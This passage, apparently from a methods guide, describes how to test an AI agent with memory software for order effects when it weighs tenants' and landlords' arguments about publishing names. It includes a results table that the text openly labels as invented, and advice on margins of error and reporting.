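This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. In a ninth, the baseline, the agent answers the question with an empty memory and no arguments. With 40 runs in each condition, one policy question takes 360 runs, and 30 policy questions take 10,800.

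The agent rates publication from 0 to 10. In half the runs, 10 means strong support, and in the other half it means strong opposition, so a habit of giving high numbers cancels out once the tester converts all ratings to the same direction. The tester also records:

- the recommendation, in the agent's own words;
- the action, meaning whether the agent uses a simulated tool that publishes the names;
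- answers to factual questions about the arguments, such as how many owners received threats;
- the text in the agent's final context, including which notes the memory software loaded and in what order.

If the agent reads the two sets of arguments in separate sessions, memory software may stamp the second set with a later time, which could make it look like an update. The tester should therefore tell the agent that both sets arrived on the same day and that a computer chose their order. The agent will also write different notes each time it reads the arguments. Forty answers from one memory would miss this variation, so it is better to build ten memories, freeze each one, and question the agent four times with each.

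The average ratings in the table are invented. Higher ratings mean more support for publication. D is the tenants-first rating minus the landlords-first rating, so a negative D again indicates a recency effect.

| Delivery | Provisional verdict | Tenants first | Landlords first | Stance (average) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context | No | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | −0.8 |
| One context | Yes | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | −1.6 |
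| Separate sessions | No | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | +2.2 |
| Separate sessions | Yes | 7.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 | +2.8 |

If the baseline rating is 5.0, reading both sides raises support by 0.8 to 1.0 points, averaged over both orders. This content effect hardly depends on how the agent receives the arguments, but the order effect does. Within one context, the agent leans towards the arguments it read last, and giving a provisional verdict doubles that lean without changing the average. Across separate sessions, it leans towards the arguments it read first.

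The record of the final context could help explain the switch. If the agent's notes on the second set of arguments are always shorter, it probably lost material while writing them. If the notes are equally complete, the cause is more likely how the agent weighs the notes or the order in which they load. The factual answers would show whether the agent had forgotten the threats or given them little weight.

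Chance could produce small differences. If ratings within a condition typically vary by about 1 point, 40 independent runs give a margin of error of about 0.44 points for D. The recency effect of −0.8 is outside that margin. The margin is wider for separate sessions, because four answers from the same memory are not independent. More runs also provide no information about other policies, so Huang based the margins of error on the number of dilemmas rather than the number of trials.

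### Reporting the mean and the spread

Averaged over all eight conditions, the invented agent has a stance of 5.9 and a D of +0.65. Reporting only these averages would suggest that it supports publication and has a mild primacy effect. But if the agent recommends any policy it rates above 5, it will usually advise against publication when it works across sessions and hears from the landlords first.

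Averaging over orders is still the right way to estimate an agent's stance. But if the housing office's software always loads the oldest notes first, the agent may never express that average stance in practice. Two agents could both average 6.0, one with ratings of 5.9 and 6.1 in the two orders and the other with 3.5 and 8.5. Only the second would change its recommendation with the order.

A published result should give the average stance for each order and the overall stance. It should separately report how much the stance varies between orders, between repeated runs and between separately built memories. It should also state how often the recommendation and the action changed with the order, minus how often they changed when the order stayed the same. The same table should include ties, refusals and discarded verdicts. If the tester knows which order the deployed software uses, the table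 should list the result for that order separately.

Readers also need the model version, reasoning setting, memory software and test dates, since changing any of them can alter the order effect. They need to know how many questions were close, too, because a low rate of changed recommendations means little if the agent had a firm view on nearly every question.
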